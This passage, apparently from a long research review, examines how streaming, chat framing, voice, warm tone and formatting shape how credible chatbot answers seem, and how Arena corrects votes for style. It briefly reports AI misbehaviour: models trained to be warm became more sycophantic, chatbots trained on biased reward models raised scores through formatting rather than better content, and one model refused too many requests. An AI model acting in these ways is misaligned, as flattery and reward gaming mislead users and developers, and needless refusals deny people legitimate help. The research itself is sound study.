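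Trust after the first question didn't differ significantly between the groups, averaging 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's text and 4.99 for Google's. The drop in trust after people learned that an answer had been wrong was also similar in both groups. But participants didn't know which kind of AI had produced the advice, and the same assistant presented both kinds. The experiment compared two styles of writing in the same medium, so it doesn't contradict Anderl and colleagues.

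### Is moving text harder to check?

There is only weak evidence that streaming makes chat answers more believable by making them harder to check. The idea is that readers can skim a finished page and jump back to compare sentences, but have to follow the pace of text as it arrives. In both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, however, people found the streamed answers about as easy to understand as the encyclopedia page and reported similar mental effort. The Polish chat screenshots were static, and they still made false claims more believable.

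Text may be easier to understand when it appears at a moderate pace. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) cite an older experiment in which people understood text on computer displays better at 30 characters per second than at 15 or 960. In their own experiment, 297 people imagined writing with an AI tool while text appeared in one of five ways. Participants rated text highest for quality when it arrived at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than most people read. They found text less trustworthy when it appeared backwards or in random order. The texts were stories and business documents, so the ratings concern the quality of writing more than the truth of a claim.

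The strongest evidence that people judge text more favorably when it streams comes from ordinary use. Visitors to compar:IA, a French government website, put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either streamed a new answer or showed a stored one all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 texts that had appeared both ways. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call it incorrect when it appeared all at once.

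Waiting time alone did not produce this effect. When busy servers slowed the streamed answers, doubling the wait raised an answer's chance of winning by at most about 1.4 percentage points. People may give credit for work they can see being done, or they may find text easier to follow as it arrives, but Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

The effect may be smaller in an ordinary chat window, where there is only one answer. On compar:IA, a finished block of text often appeared beside an answer still being written and may have looked like a stock reply. Votes also measure preference, and the comparison did not separate correct answers from wrong ones, so it supports the idea that streaming makes a text seem better but doesn't show whether streaming hides errors.

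### The feeling of a conversation

People normally assume that a person talking to them is trying to tell the truth. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as an unwritten rule of conversation, and Anderl and colleagues suggest that readers extend it to software that seems to talk. Their measurements fit this idea. In the first experiment, people rated how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being, and gave ChatGPT 3.72 out of 7 and Wikipedia 2.49. Those who felt this more strongly also found the answers more credible. The wording was the same in every medium, so the effect does not require a chatty tone, although a chatty tone might strengthen it.

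This evidence is only a correlation, since the researchers did not vary the feeling itself. People may have described the source as more intelligent because they already found its answer convincing. Participants also watched a recording of someone else's conversation, and Anderl and colleagues expect a stronger effect when people ask their own questions. That seems plausible, but people in a real conversation can also ask a follow-up question that exposes a mistake.

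The forum result partly supports the conversational explanation. People gave false claims even higher ratings in a forum post than in a ChatGPT reply, so the effect isn't unique to AI. But the forum username hinted at expertise, which might explain the higher ratings just as well.

Conversation can make people more alert to some faults, such as missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant whose inspection grade was sometimes missing. They reacted much more negatively to a missing grade in a conversation than in a listing styled like the review site Yelp, and they were more likely to mention it when explaining their decision. A chat could therefore make an evasive reply more obvious while also making a false statement easier to accept.

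### Voices and robots

The most consistent result in Anderl and colleagues' experiments was for speech, and it matches earlier work on smart speakers. The University of Tübingen describes an experiment in which a passage listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. People noticed contradictions of this kind less often when they heard them than when they read them. Listeners can't look back at the first sentence, so they have to remember it to notice that the second conflicts with it.

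A small laboratory experiment seems to point the other way. In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 16 people ask health questions through a text chat, an Amazon smart speaker and a home-made talking robot, all connected to GPT-4. Participants trusted information from the text chat significantly more than information from the robot. Their trust in information from the smart speaker did not differ significantly from their trust in either of the others, but with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

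Sun and colleagues, however, used a trust questionnaire that covered usefulness and readability as well as credibility, and they planted no errors for people to find. Each person also used all three devices and could compare them. In interviews, participants preferred text because it was familiar and they could go back over it, and one said that with text "I can see everything". People may prefer text for good reasons and still miss more errors when listening.

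### Does the brand matter?

The ChatGPT name or the Wikipedia logo could have produced some of these differences, so Anderl and colleagues removed the branding for half the people in their second experiment. Removing it did not change average credibility (p = 0.97), and the differences between media stayed much the same. People could still see that they were looking at a chatbot or an encyclopedia, so the test shows only that the brand names were not needed to produce the differences.

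A brand may matter more when it belongs to an institution people know. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Bush and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students and staff at a German university that offers its own chatbot, a commercial language model in an interface with the university's logo and colours. The 116 people who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's version more, felt that it protected their privacy better and reported fewer hallucinations (plausible but false statements) from it.

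This was a survey of existing users, so the logo is only one possible cause. Hannig and colleagues asked about the systems in general, whereas Anderl and colleagues' branding test used ratings of individual answers. General trust in a source had already been found to predict such ratings poorly. The placement of warnings also differed, with ChatGPT keeping a reminder about mistakes below the text box and the university's chatbot showing one only on the login page. People may have reported fewer hallucinations from the university's chatbot because it produced fewer, or because they were less alert to them.

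## Does a warm or chatty tone make false answers more believable?

Anderl and colleagues used the same wording in every medium, so their results show the effect of a chat window without added friendly language. Commercial chatbots often add such language by greeting the user, praising the question and offering more help. In its published prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to use a warm tone.

Experiments suggest that friendly wording makes false answers more believable. Most of them keep the claims fixed and rewrite the sentences around them, so they test only how tone affects readers. A friendly tone could also spread false beliefs by changing the claims a model makes, since training a model to be warm can make its answers less reliable.

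### A chatty assistant with false medical advice

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 American adults to help test a new AI health assistant. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data. According to a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), each participant sent the assistant a ready-made prompt and got a reply containing false information. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

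Liao and Sundar randomly gave each person a chatty or a plainer assistant. The chatty one greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and typed its replies letter by letter, while the plainer one did none of this, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) in the Russian online newspaper Век. People trusted the chatty assistant more, even though both gave false information.

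Liao and Sundar explain this by the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. People who apply it have a reason to doubt a chatbot's advice. Small talk makes the assistant seem less mechanical, so people apply the rule less and trust the assistant more. According to Век, the chatty style did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective, so on this account people trusted it more because they had less reason to doubt it.

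The cause of the effect is less certain than the effect itself. An earlier conference abstract of *Chat but Verify*, also based on 477 people, attributed the effect to the "social presence heuristic" instead, which concerns the feeling of dealing with another social being. Both explanations could be right, and the experiment cannot easily separate them because Liao and Sundar randomised the assistant's style, not people's ideas about machines.

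The chatty version also displayed its answers letter by letter. Text that appears gradually can seem more credible even when the wording is the same, so this animation may account for some of the extra trust. A cleaner test would give both assistants the same animation and change only the words.

A larger limitation is that the assistant gave every participant false information. The results therefore show that chatty replies can increase belief in false claims, but they don't show whether chatty replies make people worse at telling false claims from true ones.

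### Were the people who checked already sceptical?

The experiment also tested a remedy. Some participants had no way to check the information, some saw only a cue, some had to press a button to check it before continuing, and the rest had a button they could ignore. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a checking button that did not work. Both report that the cue alone did little or nothing to reduce trust.

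Credibility fell only among people who used a button. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to press it, 61 did and the other 61 moved on without checking.

Comparing people who pressed the button with people who didn't would be misleading if those who pressed it already had doubts. Suppose half of the group would rate a claim 5 out of 7 for credibility and the other half would rate it 3. If only the doubters press the button, and they learn nothing from it, their average rating will still be two points lower than everyone else's.

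There is good reason to expect such a difference. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to verify an answer when they already doubted its accuracy. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a situation at once to see which ones affect a choice.

The required check avoids this problem because Liao and Sundar chose at random who had to press the button. The required group therefore had roughly the same mix of trusting and sceptical people as the group with no button, so lower belief in the required group is evidence that checking itself lowers belief. The finding that credibility fell among people who acted on the option includes this group, so it is more convincing than a comparison of volunteers alone.

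An optional button helps less than a required one because it only affects people who use it. If checking lowers a false claim's credibility by one point and half of users check, its average credibility falls by about half a point. It may fall by less if the most trusting people skip the check, because their belief has the most room to fall.

### The same people check every time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded who checked a chatbot's answers in a more natural setting. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the page. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot answered French Guiana, a French territory rather than a country, when the correct answer at the time was Suriname. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones and earned a small bonus for accuracy.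 Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a web search button or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. People were no more likely to open such a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to open one when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that judgement was not a reliable sign of a wrong answer, and it also led them to reject correct answers.

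People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside page. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". This suggests that people who choose to check may already differ from those who don't. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so checking may also have influenced their trust.

Opening ordinary web pages didn't significantly improve accuracy. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore come from other traits of people who use several AI tools, so the result only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that people check one chatbot with another.

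### A warm answer to a trivia question

Yazan and colleagues also randomly gave each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. They generated the neutral answers and had the warm chatbot rewrite them, so that only the style would differ. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

The table below converts the main results into odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the warm chatbot, and 1 means no difference. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

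| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | Range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.030 |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was right | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 | 0.057 |
| Chose the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.347 |
| Chose the correct answer, all questions | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 0.225 |

Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate ranges from 52% to 80%, so the effect could be slight or large.

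The first two rows show almost identical estimates of warmth's effect on agreement with wrong and right answers, and their ranges overlap almost completely. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increased agreement specifically when the chatbot was wrong, because only that result passed the usual threshold of 0.05, but estimates this similar do not support such a sharp distinction. A simpler reading is that warmth made people more willing to accept any answer, as expected of a cue unrelated to accuracy.

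This reading also explains why warmth did not significantly change accuracy. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so the gains from accepting more right answers and the losses from accepting more wrong ones roughly cancelled out. The losses were probably a little smaller than the gains because the questions had four options, and some people whom the warm chatbot persuaded of a wrong answer would otherwise have picked another wrong one.

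The evidence is modest. Warmth reached significance in only one of the nine regression models in the paper that include it. Many people dropped out when they learned they would have to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. But participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78, against 5.66 for the warm one), so a colder comparison might have produced a larger effect.

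Only seven of the 199 people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they had decided whether to trust its answers, and four of those seven disliked it. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues think warmth influences people without their noticing. That is possible, but people may also notice an influence and leave it out because it seems too minor to mention.

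### Do people want a human-like chatbot more than an accurate one?

Some people say they would accept a risk of errors for a more human-like chatbot. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans: 113 who used both Google and ChatGPT daily, and 60 who used only Google daily.

| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
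|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |

Daily ChatGPT users found it more human-like, trusted it more and were readier to accept errors. But the survey can't show whether people use ChatGPT because they trust it or come to trust it through use. The statement about accepting errors also combines a preference with a risk of unstated size, so someone could agree with it while expecting errors to be rare.

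Designers can change how human a system seems. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text with speech. People found it more human-like when it spoke.

People's backgrounds may matter more than tone. Dandan Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, analysed conversations in which Americans asked ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. People rated replies with more positive language as more credible, but individual differences best explained the ratings. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed the issue, already knew ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. The link with positive language is a correlation, and ChatGPT may have written more positively about some claims than others.

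### Careful, agreeable or outgoing?

"Warm" and "chatty" can describe different kinds of friendliness, which can have opposite effects. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of a chatbot recommending sights in Iceland, giving a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and summarising the film *Song of the Sea*. They had asked GPT-4 to rewrite each answer in the style of a person high or low in one of the Big Five personality traits. Each participant saw one trait at different levels and rated how credible the information was.

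| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (organised, dutiful) | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness (kind, trusting) | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Openness (curious, original) | 4.87 | 5.06 |
| Extraversion (outgoing, energetic) | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism (anxious, tense) | 4.58 | 5.20 |

The scale ran from 1 to 7, and every difference except the one for openness was statistically significant. People found agreeable answers more credible than disagreeable ones, which fits the findings on warmth. They found outgoing answers less credible than reserved ones, although Byeon and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Byeon and colleagues suggest that people expect different behaviour from a chatbot than from a person, and that an energetic chatbot may seem unreliable.

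This conflicts less directly with the result for the chatty health assistant than it might appear to, because the two studies put people in different positions. Liao and Sundar's assistant remembered what people had told it and replied to them in a live exchange, while Byeon and colleagues' participants looked at screenshots of someone else's conversation. Enthusiasm may be more annoying to someone reading a conversation than to someone taking part in it. In addition, GPT-4 could alter several traits at once when asked to change one. When the researchers used participants' impressions of all five traits to predict credibility, the effect of extraversion was small and no longer significant (p = 0.06).

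Agreeable answers could also have been rated highly because people disliked the disagreeable ones. The disagreeable chatbot described the film as "a lesson in why it's not a waste to care about old myths". Comparing kind text with dismissive text doesn't show how much credibility kindness adds to a neutral answer.

### When tone changes the facts

Conscientiousness had the largest effect in Byeon and colleagues' experiment, but the conscientious answers differed from the careless ones in content as well as tone. They averaged 208 words, compared with 141 for the careless answers, and gave more information. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements and timings, whereas the careless one told the cook to "chop up a few cloves" of garlic, so people had a good reason to find the conscientious recipe more credible. The researchers also did not vary whether the answers were accurate, so the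 ratings cannot show whether any of these personalities made mistakes harder to notice.

Yazan and colleagues came closer to isolating tone because they added friendly phrases to an existing answer. By contrast, a company that wants a friendly chatbot prompts or trains the model to be warm, which can change the facts in its answers as well as the tone.

Oxford researchers studied this risk in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They rewrote model responses in a warmer style for training. The instructions for rewriting were to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while preserving "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content" and staying close to the original length. The instructions also ruled out emojis, so the style was subtler than that of Yazan and colleagues' chatbot.

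The warm models became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. This result is more worrying because the rewriting of the training examples included precautions against adding errors. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to validate people's feelings also becomes more likely to validate their mistaken beliefs.

A warm model could therefore mislead people both by making more errors and by making each error more believable. Suppose a neutral model gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and readers accept 70% of them, or 14. If friendly wording raises acceptance to 80%, readers accept 16. If training for warmth also raises the number of wrong answers to 25, they accept 20. An experiment that changes only the tone of a fixed set of answers would detect only the increase from 14 to 16.

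The two problems have different remedies. A company can measure the loss of accuracy by asking the neutral and warm models the same questions and grading the replies. It can then try to correct the loss through further training, but better accuracy would not stop readers from trusting a friendly wrong answer more than a neutral one.

### Keeping people asking

Friendliness has benefits that credibility ratings don't measure. Byeon and colleagues review earlier research in which people preferred an outgoing health chatbot after using it repeatedly. In mental health care, where treatment depends on patients describing their symptoms, a conscientious chatbot drew longer and more engaged replies. According to Век, Liao and Sundar see no problem with a friendly tone for writing a poem or a joke, and are concerned only about subjects such as health, where accuracy is critical.

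A tone that encourages follow-up questions might help people catch errors. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants were more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. This is a correlation, but it compares each person with themselves, so differences between curious and incurious people can't alone explain it.

The warm chatbot in that experiment ended every answer by inviting people to explore the topic further, but they were no more likely to write back than people who used the neutral chatbot. About 60% of all participants never sent a message. The estimated difference is too imprecise to rule out a benefit from the warm tone, and people answering six trivia questions have little reason to start a conversation. A friendly tone may encourage more replies from someone who returns to a chatbot for weeks about an illness.

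## Does formatting change which answers people prefer?

One chatbot might answer a question in two plain paragraphs, while another uses a heading, six bullet points and some bold phrases. Most of the evidence on how people respond to these differences comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Voters tend to choose longer answers and, to a much smaller extent, more heavily formatted ones. We can learn little from their votes about whether formatting makes an answer more believable, because voters only report which answer they prefer.

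### How Arena turns votes into scores

A research group called LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". The site shows the models' names after the vote, and any votes cast once the names are visible don't affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

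Visitors can ask about anything. In mid-2025, about 26% of conversations involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Many votes therefore concern requests for poems, programs and advice, which may have no single correct answer.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise votes into scores. It gives each AI model a positive strength, *s*, and assumes that

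chance that A beats B = *s*_A ÷ (*s*_A + *s*_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their contests. Writing each strength as a logarithm, β = ln *s*, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *s*_A gives an equivalent formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to every model's score would change nothing. Arena fixes one model's score and measures the others against it. A regression then finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable.

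### Giving length its own score

In this basic version, a model that wins because it writes long answers gets the same credit as one that wins because it is right. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control" to separate the two. It adds four differences between the answers to the regression, covering their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄))

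Each *z* is a difference in style, and the regression estimates each coefficient γ from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the coefficient for length rises and the scores of models that write long answers fall.

The differences are proportional. If one answer has *a* tokens and the other has *b*, then

*z* = normalise((*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*))

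Before the outer "normalise" step, a 520-token answer has an advantage of 0.02 over a 500-token one, while a 40-token answer has an advantage of 0.33 over a 20-token one, though both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS does not define this step, but it probably means dividing by the standard deviation, a common way to put different features on the same scale. One unit would then be a fairly typical gap between two answers.

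*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, estimates how individual features of an answer affect votes. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of votes, assuming equally strong models whose answers differ only in that feature.

| Feature | Coefficient | Predicted share of votes with a one-unit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | 55.9% |
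| Headers | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold type | 0.014 | 50.3% |

If two models are equally strong (β_A = β_B) and their answers differ only by one unit of length, the predicted chance that people prefer the longer answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.238), or about 56%. A one-unit advantage in all four features raises that chance only to 57.5%, so length accounts for most of the increase over 50%.

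The prediction depends on what a unit means. If the regression used the raw proportions instead, an answer twice as long as the other would have an advantage of a third of a unit, and the prediction would fall to 52%.

An advantage of six percentage points can still change a ranking. On the rating scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, that advantage (0.238 in log-odds) is worth about 41 points. In a December 2025 ranking on LMArena's *Text Arena* page, 34 points separated first place from tenth, although the margins of error for some of those models were wider than that.

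Larger differences in length go with larger differences in votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes users cast during their own conversations in the company's chat app. The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These figures are unadjusted, so they include any real difference in quality between long and short answers.

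### Which models moved

Style control began as an attempt to explain a puzzle. In summer 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS recalculated the ranking with three sets of controls:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling length | Controlling formatting | Controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
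| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The two small models dropped and both Claude models rose. With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard questions, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

Controlling for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length did, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. One reason is that the coefficient for lists was 0.031 when the regression included length and 0.111 when it didn't. Longer answers contain more lists, so when the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists includes some of length's effect. The coefficient for length might also shrink if the researchers could add a measure of quality.

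Scale AI found similar changes in rank among newer models. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown, and it rose from ninth to fifth when only formatting was controlled for, but was ninth again with all three controls.

Voters in Scale AI's app also favoured answers that took longer to load, and the company suggests they associate a wait with careful work. On the French voting site compar:IA, doubling the wait made very little difference, so the slower models in Scale AI's app may have been better in ways the regression didn't capture.

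### Adding tone and emoji

In 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the tone of the chatbot's messages in each conversation on a five-level scale, from very negative to very positive. When the regression included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

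Users preferred very positive answers to neutral ones 64% of the time and to negative ones 78% of the time. They also preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and enjoy it when it does. The number of emoji had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004.

Tone has a much smaller effect in the regression than in the raw figures. The coefficients are 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, a difference of about 0.054. Chen, Chiang and colleagues don't say how they scaled these features, but even if going from neutral to very positive changed each by three units, the predicted share would be only about 54%. Most of the gap between 50% and the raw 64% must then come from other things that go with enthusiasm, such as longer answers or better models.

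A dispute about Llama 4 that month involved both tone and formatting. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of its contests for public inspection and added the version Meta had made public.

### Arena's current rankings

Arena has kept its control for length and formatting, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. In November 2026, the *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, described the style-controlled text ranking as the default view. Arena's list of published rankings includes none that controls for sentiment.

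The method doesn't necessarily work for other kinds of answer. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its search ranking to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there. Search answers also carry citations, which may themselves attract votes.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Since May, Arena's regression has included a term for each of these biases, as it already did for style. An answer's position on the screen is unrelated to its quality, so the preference for the left is better evidence of a pure presentation effect than any of the style coefficients.

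### Do AI judges share the preference?

Collecting human votes is slow, so developers often use models instead. A language-model judge is an ordinary model, such as GPT-4, that receives two answers and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots.

To test these substitutes, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that contained a feature such as bold type and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. They made 200 pairs for each feature and recorded how often each judge or reward model preferred the version that had it. An unbiased one would score about 50%. Some of the results were:

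| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Links | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 26.5% |

All the models except Zephyr-Beta strongly favoured bold type, but their preferences for emoji and links varied. ArmoRM scores an answer on several qualities separately, which may explain why it showed no preference for lists. The results for links are harder to interpret than those for bold type, because deleting a link can remove something useful. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

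No people judged these pairs. To study human preferences, Zhang and colleagues compared the winning and losing answers in about 50,000 votes from Arena. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the winners and 31.7% of the losers, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gap for bold type was much wider in a separate collection judged by GPT-4, where it appeared in 42.8% of the winners and 16.8% of the losers. The abstract of *From Lists to Emojis* includes people among the judges with strong biases towards formats such as links and emoji, but Zhang and colleagues conclude from their analysis that people do not share GPT-4's preference for those two.

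Winning answers on Arena were also 32 words longer on average than losing ones, so the human preference figures can't separate the effect of formatting from that of length. The figures are consistent with Arena's regression, in which lists and bold type have small positive effects and emoji have none.

Another result suggests that style affects GPT-4's judgments more than people's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as its judge, by estimating which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still reflected people's preference for length. If people had shared the judge's preference to the same degree, removing it from the benchmark would have made the match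 worse.

### How a preference becomes a habit

A small bias in the training data can produce a large one in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons from which they had removed every answer containing lists or bold type. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version always won:

| Share of biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
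|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each column comes from separate models trained on one kind of biased pair. The collection had 71,600 comparisons before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the model could learn nothing else from them. Real votes are noisier, and it would probably take more of them to have the same effect.

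Zhang and colleagues then used biased reward models to train chatbots. In the simplest method, a chatbot wrote several answers to each question, the reward model picked the best and worst, and training made answers like the best one more likely. The chatbots came to use more lists and bold type. The increase was larger when training ran in rounds, with the partly trained chatbot writing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round on 20,000 questions, a chatbot had about as much bias as one trained on 60,000 questions in a single pass, and further rounds added more. Zhang and colleagues explain that training changes the format of answers because this is an easier way to raise their scores than improving the content.

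Repeated rounds of training can make a style much more common even if voters only mildly prefer it. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers have a certain style, and that style wins 56% of votes when everything else is equal. Its odds of winning are then about 1.27 to 1. If each round of training multiplies the odds of using the style by 1.27, its share grows from 20% to about 45% after five rounds and 73% after ten. Real training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would slow this growth.

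The feedback loop is complete when people vote on the new answers and developers train on those votes. Parts of this loop are visible at Arena, which shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models, to help improve those models. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models since July 2026 using reward models built from millions of users' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some companies have had much more access to Arena's data than others, and that this lets them fit their models to the site.

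None of this proves that votes are why chatbots use so many bullet points. Developers also train on data they don't publish, and people may have written lists into the examples that models first learned from. However, companies have less reason to add formatting when a ranking controls for style, and Anthropic instructs Claude in its published prompt to keep formatting to a minimum.

Developers can also correct the reward model. Deleting every pair that contained the formatting removed 57% of the data and produced a worse model. Zhang and colleagues had more success training a reward model to score quality and format separately, much as style control does with votes. The model's preference for bold type fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in how well it judged quality on a standard test.

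### What votes can't settle

Arena chooses the models in a contest at random, but not the length or layout of their answers. LMSYS acknowledges that length may be correlated with quality. For example, a worked explanation of a maths problem makes an answer longer and more likely to be right.

Refusals can have a similar effect. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a 2024 newsletter article from Interconnects, reports on contests between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, but Claude also refused too many requests. If refusals were always short and plain, and always lost, the regression would give length and formatting positive coefficients even if voters cared about neither.

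Style control can therefore lower a model's score too much when its answers are long because they are thorough. It can also lower a score too little if the four features miss something voters like, such as short paragraphs. The controlled ranking helps show how much the order depends on style, but it isn't a ranking by accuracy.

Even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would not show what they believe. Someone asking about a company's rules on working from home might vote for a bulleted answer because it is quicker to scan, while believing a plain paragraph just as much. Longer explanations may also make readers more confident, but votes don't record confidence. The closest evidence that polish can outweigh truth is an earlier study by Wu and Aji, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had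 grammatical mistakes. But that study concerned length and grammar rather than layout, and its quality ratings don't measure belief.

Very few experiments change only the formatting of a chat answer and then measure comprehension, belief or the ability to spot errors. Huschens and colleagues came close and found no difference, but they compared whole page designs and gave readers no major errors to spot. The German experiment on sunscreen changed headings and movement together, so it can't isolate the effect of headings.

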